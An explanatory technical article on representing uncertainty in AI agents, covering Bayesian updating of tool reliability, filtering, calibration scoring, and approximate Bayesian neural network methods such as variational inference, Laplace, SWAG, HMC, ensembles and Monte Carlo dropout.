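# Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and explicit probabilistic updating as sources of uncertainty in AI agents

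## What does explicit probabilistic updating do, and how can uncertainty be tested?

An AI agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and is affected by the results. It cannot observe much of what matters to its choices, such as whether a web page is accurate, whether a patch of road is icy or what a user actually wants. It therefore needs some measure of its uncertainty, which researchers can provide in two main ways. The first is to build uncertainty into a neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of a single value for each. Monte Carlo dropout, a less computationally demanding substitute, repeats a prediction with random units switched off and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. The second way is explicit updating, in which the agent keeps a stated probability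 for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever an observation arrives. For small problems, anyone can do this by hand and check the result, which makes it a natural standard for judging the neural-network methods.

Take an agent run by a large language model that can call a web search, a code runner or another model. Such tools are sometimes wrong, and agents handle this badly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted what tools returned to 14 models and counted how often the planted error reached the final answer. With plausible errors, it did so in 68.0% of web-search cases, 40.1% of cases with a second model as the tool, and 35.5% with a code runner. On search questions that the models had answered correctly without any tool, the false return displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 models knew unaided that Laika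 was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results. (The experimenters planted the errors, so these figures measure how agents react to a bad return, and not how often ordinary tools produce one.)

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive tool feedback with matched agents that receive no task evidence. Reliable feedback clearly helped, so ignoring tools is not a solution. But persistently misleading feedback could leave an agent worse off than no feedback. The agent therefore needs to estimate how reliable each tool is, and a single best guess per tool is not enough.

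An example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why. Suppose tool A has succeeded on 600 of 1,000 calls, tool B on 400 of 1,000, and tool C on 2 of 5. The best guesses for B and C are both near 0.4, so an agent that keeps only best guesses treats them alike and goes on using A. But B has virtually no chance of being better than A, while C has about an 18% chance. A few more calls to C may therefore be worthwhile, but further calls to B are not. The agent needs a probability distribution over each tool's success rate to tell B and C apart.

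### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Write $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, here the tool's success rate, and $D$ for the data observed so far. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'.$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the distribution over possible values of $\theta$ before seeing the data. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the data if $\theta$ were the true value. The denominator, $p(D)$, averages the likelihood over every candidate value $\theta'$. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) calls it the evidence. Dividing by it makes the result, the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, add up to one.

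An agent usually cares about the next outcome more than about $\theta$ itself. For that it uses the posterior predictive, where $y^*$ stands for the next outcome:

$$p(y^* \mid D) = \int p(y^* \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The formula averages the forecasts from all candidate values of $\theta$, weighted by the posterior. It assumes that once $\theta$ is known, past data give no further information about the next outcome.

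Now suppose the agent can check afterwards whether each tool return was right. It starts with no information about the success rate $\theta$, so its prior is uniform between 0 and 1, which is the Beta(1,1) distribution. A Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution has density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and variance $\alpha\beta/\big((\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)\big)$.

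The tool then succeeds 8 times and fails twice. The likelihood of any particular sequence with those counts is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$. Multiplying by the flat prior changes nothing, and dividing by the evidence, 1/495, gives a posterior density of $495\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$, which is Beta(9,3). In general, each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so the agent can update by counting.

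| Observed | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | Beta(81,21) | 0.79 | 0.04 | under 0.01% |

The mean is also the posterior predictive probability that the next call succeeds. After ten calls it is 0.75, below the raw frequency of 0.8, because the prior still pulls it slightly towards one half. If the agent gets 60% of such questions right unaided, the last column shows the probability that the tool is the worse option. That probability is roughly one in eight after ten calls and small enough to ignore after a hundred.

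### Four properties of exact updating

Belief narrows on average as data accumulate, though not at every step. With ten times as much data, the standard deviation fell from 0.12 to 0.04, close to the usual rule that it shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. But if the agent at Beta(9,3) sees one more failure, its belief becomes Beta(9,4) and the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.120 to 0.123, because the failure was mildly surprising.

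The likelihood depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so eight successes followed by two failures lead to the same posterior as the same ten calls in any other order. This is right when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a clinical trial designed so that the order in which patients enter has no effect. The paper also refers to a converse theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which states that, under mild conditions, a forecaster whose probabilities do not depend on order forecasts as if it had a prior and a likelihood, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

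Updating in steps gives the same answer as updating all at once. After 5 successes and 1 failure, the agent's posterior is Beta(6,2). It uses this as its new prior, sees 3 more successes and 1 more failure, and arrives at Beta(9,3), the same posterior it would get from all ten observations at once. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, explain that this requires the old data to carry no further information about the new data once $\theta$ is given. When this condition holds, the agent can discard its history and keep only the posterior.

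The fourth property is less obvious. An agent that updates exactly cannot expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. At Beta(9,3) it gives the next call a 75% chance of success. A success would raise its mean to 10/13, about 0.769, and a failure would lower it to 9/13, about 0.692. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{10}{13} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{9}{13} = 0.75,$$

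which is where it started. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The reasoning behind it is plain enough: if an agent already expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate today. As Falck and colleagues put it, an agent that fills in outcomes from its own predictions and then treats them as data should on average end up with the forecast it began with, since it has learned nothing from the world.

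The average here is over the agent's own predictions. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) proves the property for this average, assuming the agent keeps a single prior. If the tool's true success rate is 0.5, an agent's belief of 0.75 will drift downwards without violating the property.

### Hidden states that change, and unknown functions

All of this assumes a fixed success rate. Suppose the tool breaks just after the agent has reached Beta(81,21), and the next 20 calls all fail. The agent moves to Beta(81,41), so it still expects the broken tool to succeed 66% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.04. It has calculated the update correctly, but its model wrongly assumes that the success rate hasn't changed. Kessler and colleagues show the same problem with Gaussian data whose mean jumps from −1 to 1 halfway through. Exact updating under a fixed-mean model ends up tracking the average of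 the two periods.

The remedy is to model the change. Filtering is explicit updating for a hidden state that moves, and it alternates two steps. With $z_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $y_{1:t}$ for the observations up to then, the agent first predicts and then corrects:

$$p(z_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{z_{t-1}} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(z_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1}),$$

$$p(z_t \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_t \mid z_t)\,p(z_t \mid y_{1:t-1}).$$

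Suppose a tool is either working, in which case 90% of calls succeed, or broken, in which case 20% do. Before each call, it has a 5% chance of switching from one state to the other. The agent starts out 95% sure that the tool works, and the prediction step lowers this to 90.5% to allow for a switch. If the call then fails, the correction step lowers the belief to 54%, because a failure is eight times as likely if the tool is broken (0.8 against 0.1). A second failure lowers it to 13%. The agent can therefore tell after two calls that the tool is probably broken, which it could not do after twenty under the fixed-rate model.

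The order of observations now matters because recent ones are more informative about the present. When the state is continuous and evolves linearly with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter computes the two steps exactly. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a program that coordinates several language-model agents to such a filter, with the agents' messages as noisy sensor readings.

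Exact updating is also possible for some unknown functions, such as a tool's accuracy as it varies with the length of a query. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel, $k(x,x')$, states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. If the prior mean is zero and the agent observes one value $y_1$ at input $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean and variance at any other input $x$ are

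$$m(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)\,y_1}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

With more observations, a matrix replaces the denominator, and the time needed for the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations. Take the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, a noise variance of 0.1 and one observation at $x=0$. The standard deviation of the function is then 0.30 at $x=0$, 0.82 at $x=1$ and 1.00 at $x=3$, where the agent is back to its prior. People hope that a Bayesian neural network will also become more uncertain away from the data. In a Gaussian process, this behavior comes from the kernel, which is part of the prior, so the uncertainty is only as sensible as the kernel. *The Bayesian Reflex* (Bhattacharya, Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) treats both the Kalman filter and Gaussian processes as tools for systems that keep learning while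 they operate.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast of 0.75 mixes two things. The agent doesn't know the tool's success rate, and even if it did, it would not know how the next call will turn out. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, noise that no amount of data removes. For a single call the variance of the outcome splits exactly into the two:

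$$\underbrace{0.1875}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.1731}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{0.0144}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

at Beta(9,3). At Beta(81,21) the epistemic part falls to 0.0016 and the aleatoric part barely changes. Falck and colleagues add that "irreducible" is relative to what the agent records. If the tool fails mainly on long queries, then recording query length turns some of the noise into something the agent can learn.

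A single forecast does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. An agent certain that a tool's success rate is 0.75 and an agent at Beta(9,3) give the same probability of success on the next call, but their forecasts for several calls differ. The certain agent gives ten successes in a row a probability of 5.6%, while the agent at Beta(9,3) gives 12.4%, because the success rate may be much higher than 0.75. Measuring a black-box forecaster's epistemic uncertainty therefore requires its joint forecasts for sequences or an internal distribution, such as one over weights.

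### Scoring stated probabilities

Nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event, so testers compare many forecasts with what happened. The most common standard is calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Users can take a calibrated probability at face value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of someone who should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, following that rule is the best policy based on the forecast alone, even when a better forecast exists.

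The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_m$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|.$$

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates of calibration error are systematically biased and sensitive to the number of bins. For example, suppose an agent makes 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 35 are right. If each confidence level has its own bin, the agent is overconfident by 0.1 in one and underconfident by 0.1 in the other, so the calibration error is 0.1. If all 100 predictions share one bin, average confidence and accuracy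 are both 0.75, so the error is 0. Small differences in published calibration errors therefore deserve little weight unless the binning was the same.

Guo and colleagues used this measure to show that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) finds that some later neural network families are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

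Calibration leaves out how much a forecaster knows. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on the correct days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. To separate them a tester needs a score that also rewards informative forecasts. One is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

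$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ the outcome. It is at most zero, and higher is better. The perfect forecaster scores 0 and the 50% forecaster scores −0.69. A third forecaster, who says 75% before rain and 25% before sun, is miscalibrated and still scores −0.29, much better than the calibrated one who says 50%. In expectation only the true probabilities achieve the best score. The logarithm also punishes confident mistakes heavily: giving 1% to something that then happens costs 4.6 on that one forecast.

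Each of these scores measures a forecaster's performance on a particular stream of inputs, and the stream can change. Suppose a search tool is right on 90% of questions about stable facts and 50% of questions about breaking news. If four questions in five are about stable facts, its overall rate is 82%, and an agent that always states 82% is calibrated. If users then start asking about breaking news four times in five, the rate drops to 58%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between each input and the correct output does not. An agent that had learned to state 90% for stable facts and 50% for breaking news would have stayed calibrated.

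Wholly unfamiliar inputs are a different problem. If a classifier of handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe, none of its ten options is right, so a tester has no correct answer to calibrate its confidence against. The tester can only check whether its uncertainty is visibly higher than on digits. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a regression example in which a model is trained on one stretch of a sine curve. Outside that stretch the predictions are wrong, but the stated uncertainty widens, and a user who compares it with the uncertainty inside can tell that something is wrong. Researchers often call both problems "out-of-distribution", though a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

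### Calibration, coherence and the belief state

Good calibration is not evidence that an agent updates correctly. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated. This forecaster learns nothing from observations, yet it also has the martingale property, because a belief that never changes has an expected change of zero. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) accordingly treats that property as necessary for coherent updating and examines what else is needed. The base-rate forecaster can be detected because its belief doesn't narrow with data and its log-likelihood stays poor when the evidence is informative.

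An agent can also follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be miscalibrated. An agent that starts with Beta(90,10), a strong prior that a tool succeeds about 90% of the time, and then sees 5 successes and 5 failures will estimate the success rate at 86%. If the true rate is 50%, the agent's forecasts will be badly miscalibrated for a long time. Coherent updating guarantees calibration only on average over the situations that the prior describes.

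A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights, which is computed from training data and stops changing when training ends. A belief state, by contrast, is a distribution over the things an agent currently cannot observe, and it changes with each observation. Papamarkou and colleagues base their proposal on this difference. They would leave the language model unchanged and have a separate controller keep a posterior over each tool's competence. The controller would update this posterior after every success or failure, much as in the Beta example, but would also take the type of task into account.

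The difference appears when a tool breaks. Suppose a Bayesian neural network, trained on old logs, predicts from a query's text that the tool has a 75% chance of success. After 49 consecutive failures, the network still gives 75% for the same query, with the same spread over its weights, while an agent that started from Beta(9,3) gives 15%. Engineers can narrow this gap in two ways. They can include the recent history in the network's input. Its output will then respond to the failures, but the distribution over weights doesn't ensure that the response follows Bayes' rule. Or they can resume training with the old posterior over weights as the new prior, as Jospin and colleagues describe for online learning. This would be correct with the exact posterior, for the same reason that updating Beta(6,2) to Beta(9,3) was correct, but the exact posterior can't be computed in practice for any but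 very small neural networks.

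## How do Bayesian neural networks approximate a posterior?

Bayes' rule applies to the weights of a neural network just as it does to a tool's success rate. The unknown quantity $\theta$ is now the full list of weights, and the likelihood is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct outputs in the training data. Ordinary training already does part of the calculation. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, it minimizes a loss of the form

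$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) - \log p(\theta).$$

The second term is the usual penalty on large weights, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centered on zero. Training therefore searches for the most probable single setting of the weights, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ (for "maximum a posteriori"), and in practice finds a local peak. The whole posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

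A computer can easily calculate the numerator for any one setting of the weights, but $Z$ is an integral over every possible setting. Trying only ten values for each of a million weights would mean evaluating $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations. Unlike in the Beta example, there is no formula for this integral in a neural network.

Prediction needs a second integral, over the posterior. The usual substitute is an average over $S$ sampled settings:

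$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_s).$$

The more the sampled networks' predictions for an input differ, the higher the epistemic uncertainty. Averaging the predictions usually takes $S$ runs of the network instead of one. The methods below differ mainly in where the samples come from.

David MacKay approximated the posterior in 1992 by fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights, and Radford Neal's 1995 thesis used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from it. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) describes Bayesian methods as the state of the art for neural networks in the late 1990s. Neither MacKay's method nor Neal's, in its original form, scaled to later networks with millions of weights.

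### Many weight settings, one function

The posterior over weights has an awkward shape, partly because different weights can compute the same function. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate this with a linear network that has one hidden unit and computes $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. If the best-fitting slope is 6, the weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all fit equally well. In a network with more hidden units, swapping two units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, and 50 units can be ordered in about $3 \times 10^{64}$ ways.

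A Gaussian prior removes some of this freedom. Its penalty is proportional to $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2$, which is 18.5 for (1, 6), 6.5 for (2, 3) and lowest, at 6, when both weights have the size $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. But (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45) remain equally probable. Their average is (0, 0), which gives $f(x) = 0$ and does not fit the data. When the posterior has separate peaks, one has to average the predictions instead of the weights.

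A Gaussian around one of the two peaks misses the other. This does no harm here because both peaks give the same predictions, but other peaks may give different ones. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, restricted the inner weights of a network to a finite list of candidates so that they could calculate the posterior predictive exactly. They constructed candidates that fitted the training data equally well and found that these could give clearly different predictions for a new input. A method that covers only one of those candidates will understate the uncertainty. How much this matters depends on the network and the data. When they drew candidates at random, one sometimes dominated, typically when the inputs had many dimensions and the number of training examples was close to the number of hidden units.

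### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the integral into an optimization problem by searching a simple family of distributions for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian, with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

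It may seem that one would need the posterior to measure the distance from it. The way round this is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. Both are computable or easy to estimate. The bound differs from the log evidence by exactly the distance of interest,

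$$\log p(D) = \text{ELBO}(q) + \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big),$$

and since the left side does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO must bring $q$ closer to the posterior. In each training step the program draws $\theta_i = m_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$ with standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$, runs the network and adjusts $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by gradient descent.

Mean-field variational inference fits a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and ignores correlations between weights. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation $q$ gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44. If a prediction is the sum of the two weights, its standard deviation should be 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62. The approximation is too narrow because the divergence heavily penalizes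 $q$ for covering regions where the posterior is small, and much less for leaving out regions where it is large.

Mean-field inference doubles the number of trainable values. For a long time, it was also hard to train. One reason is that nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from its center, which makes the gradients noisy. Farquhar (2022) examines this problem in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*.

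Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, largely removed the cost objection. Their optimizer, IVON, draws one set of weights from $q$, computes a gradient $\hat{g}$ and estimates the curvature of the loss as $\hat{g}\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$, without a separate second-derivative calculation. It keeps a running average $h$ of these estimates and sets

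$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ comes from the prior. A weight therefore gets a narrow distribution if small changes to it sharply raise the loss. The standard optimizer Adam also keeps two running averages per weight, so the cost of training is almost the same. Shen and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 773 million weights from scratch in this way. IVON still assumes independent weights, however, so it made the approximation affordable without making it less restrictive.

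### Gaussians fitted around a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It treats the loss near $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ as a bowl and reads the uncertainty from the bowl's steepness:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \big(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}})\big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$, is called the Hessian. In the tool example, the Beta(9,3) posterior peaks at 0.8, where the second derivative of the negative log density is $8/0.8^2 + 2/0.2^2 = 62.5$. The Laplace approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{62.5} = 0.13$. The true posterior has a similar standard deviation, 0.12, but a lower mean, 0.75. The approximation gives a 6% chance that the tool's success rate is below 0.6, when the true chance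 is 12%, and it assigns another 6% to success rates above 1, which are impossible. The Laplace approximation roughly matches the posterior's width near the peak but misses its skew and any other peaks.

For a whole network, the Hessian is too large to store. A network with 25 million weights would need over 600 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues review the usual economies:

- Keeping only the diagonal ignores correlations, as mean-field inference does.
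- Kronecker factorization (KFAC) represents each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two million numbers instead of a trillion.
- The last-layer version treats only the final layer as uncertain and leaves all earlier weights fixed.

Sampling weights from the resulting Gaussian can give poor predictions, because the common approximations to the Hessian match a linearized network better than the original one. Many users therefore linearize the network as well. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the Gaussian's covariance, the output has variance $J^{\top}\Sigma J$, which can be computed without sampling weights. The method is practical because it is applied after training, so it can turn a downloaded network into a Bayesian one.

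SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced, gets its Gaussian from the path of training. It takes a trained network and continues ordinary gradient descent at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights wander around the bottom of the bowl. The average of the visited weights, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, becomes the mean. Two estimates of the spread make up the covariance:

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{K-1}\hat{D}\hat{D}^{\top}\Big)\right).$$

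$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds each weight's variance along the path, and the columns of $\hat{D}$ are the last $K$ deviations from the running average. SWAG retains some correlations between weights but requires storing $K + 2$ copies of the network. It covers only the region in which the path stays. Another weakness is that its spread depends on the noise in gradient descent, and so on settings such as the learning rate, as well as on the evidence. An earlier theory gave conditions under which this noise produces posterior samples, but Maddox and colleagues found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. They instead supported SWAG empirically, by showing that the Gaussian fitted the shape of the posterior well in the directions they examined.

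### Sampling from the posterior

Sampling methods do not assume a shape. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, is ordinary training with noise added at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\nabla\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta_t) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_t}\,z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ estimates the full loss from a small batch of data. The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, while the injected noise keeps them from settling. When the two balance, the program visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The batch also adds noise, so the step size $\varepsilon_t$ has to shrink. At $\varepsilon_t = 0.0001$, the rule multiplies the gradient, including its batch noise, by 0.00005, but the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and dominates.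 As the step size approaches zero, SGLD samples from the true posterior. With steps large enough to be practical, it has some bias, and successive samples are very similar.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves further between samples. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on the loss surface and gives the ball a random push $r$. It then simulates the ball's motion for many small steps, during which the total energy $H = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$ should stay constant. At the end it accepts the new weights with probability

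$$\min\big(1,\ e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}\big).$$

This last step corrects for errors in the simulation. HMC needs the exact gradient, and thus the whole training set, at every small step of the simulation. With 50,000 examples, one step takes as much computation as 500 ordinary training steps on batches of 100, and a single sample may need many steps. In theory HMC can capture the whole posterior, but a finite run may miss some of its peaks. Researchers use it mainly as a reference for methods that need less computation.

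### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. It averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. An ensemble of ten needs ten times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and ten times as much storage. Since different starts tend to end at different peaks of the posterior, an ensemble captures disagreement between peaks that a single Gaussian misses. However, it ignores the spread around each peak and gives every peak the same weight regardless of its posterior probability.

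Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian is disputed. The original proposal did not rely on Bayesian ideas, and some later writers explicitly called them non-Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that an ensemble approximates the posterior with a few point masses at its local peaks. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023), Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derive ensembles and variational methods from the same optimization problem over probability distributions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) treats ensembles as a form of empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the prior.

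The tool example suggests that an ensemble can resemble a Bayesian method without approximating the posterior well. Ten one-parameter models trained on 8 successes and 2 failures, with a flat prior, will all end at 0.8, the posterior's only peak. The ensemble will therefore show no epistemic uncertainty, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.12. An ensemble measures how much the good solutions differ, which matches the posterior's uncertainty only when most of that uncertainty lies between solutions. This may often be the case in large networks, which would explain why ensembles are useful there, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee it.

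### Very wide networks and gaps in the data

There is one case in which the exact answer is available. Suppose each weight in a layer with $N_{\text{in}}$ inputs has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_w^2/N_{\text{in}}$. Each output is then a sum of many small random contributions, and as the layers get wider, the central limit theorem turns the prior over the network's outputs into a Gaussian process. For one hidden layer with activation function $\psi$ and output bias variance $\sigma_b^2$, the kernel is

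$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(a(x))\,\psi(a(x'))\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the input to a random hidden unit. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process, so matrix algebra replaces the integral over weights. The price is the steep cost of Gaussian processes on large datasets, and a kernel that no longer adapts its features to the data.

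The scaling of the prior matters even for networks of ordinary width. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. If every weight has the common prior with variance 1, the network's output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training, which is far too large for data on a scale of about 1.

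Foong and colleagues used the wide-network limit and HMC to check what cheaper methods do in a gap between two groups of data. They proved two results for networks with one hidden layer and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

- In a mean-field network, take two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the output variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same holds for certain lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles.
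- With Monte Carlo dropout, which one can also interpret as variational inference, the variance is a convex function of the input if dropout leaves the inputs themselves intact. Between any two points, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the ends.

The reason is short. With the first layer fixed, the output variance is

$$\sum_i \text{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}(b),$$

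because the output weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ are independent. Each term is flat and then curves upward, so their sum cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlations between weights could produce a hump, but both approximations discard them. (The mean-field proof needs a further step for the randomness in the first layer.)

If the Gaussian process from the previous section has one observation at −3 and one at 3, its standard deviation is 0.30 at both points and 1.00 halfway between them. A shallow mean-field network that matches it at the two observations can reach at most 0.43 at the midpoint, and a dropout network at most 0.30. A better optimizer or prior cannot raise these limits. In an experiment with two clusters of data, HMC and the wide-network limit gave almost the same result, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data. With mean-field and dropout networks,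 uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at the data.

The theorem does not hold for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, both families can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. Training did not find these solutions, however. In the gap, the deeper networks' standard deviation was often about ten times too small. Even when the researchers started from weights that gave the right uncertainty, maximizing the ELBO removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

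Farquhar is more optimistic about depth. He argues that multiplying several layers of independent weights produces rich correlations, so a simple distribution in a deep network may be a better choice than a complicated one in a shallow network. He would judge an approximation by how useful it is for a given task, whereas Foong and colleagues compare it with the exact posterior predictive. His three-layer example shows clear uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC does. Even in a deep network, mean-field training does not guarantee the uncertainty an agent needs to recognize gaps in its experience.

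### The case for sampling in 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that the field should stop refining restrictive approximations and sample instead. They combine two of the methods above by training a deep ensemble and then running a sampling chain from each member in parallel. The ensemble finds different peaks of the posterior, and the chains explore the area around each. They report that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as the training before it, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They would usually omit HMC's accept-or-reject step because it rejects nearly everything in high dimensions, and they consider poor starting points and too few samples to be larger sources of error than omitting it.

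Kobialka and colleagues offer a reason this might work better in large networks than one would expect from the symmetries. Using up to 10 million samples per posterior, they found that adding hidden units makes the posterior less fragmented, with separate peaks giving way to a rounder distribution that resembles the prior.

The main remaining computational burden is at prediction time, because every stored sample needs its own run of the network. Sommer and Rügamer put the total at up to 1,000 times the computation of a single network. They propose compressing many samples into a few informative ones, which is still a research problem. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged. Their runtime comparison uses a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, and several of the larger demonstrations come from their own group. Most applications so far involve millions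 of weights, so the argument is convincing for moderately sized networks but remains a forecast for the largest.

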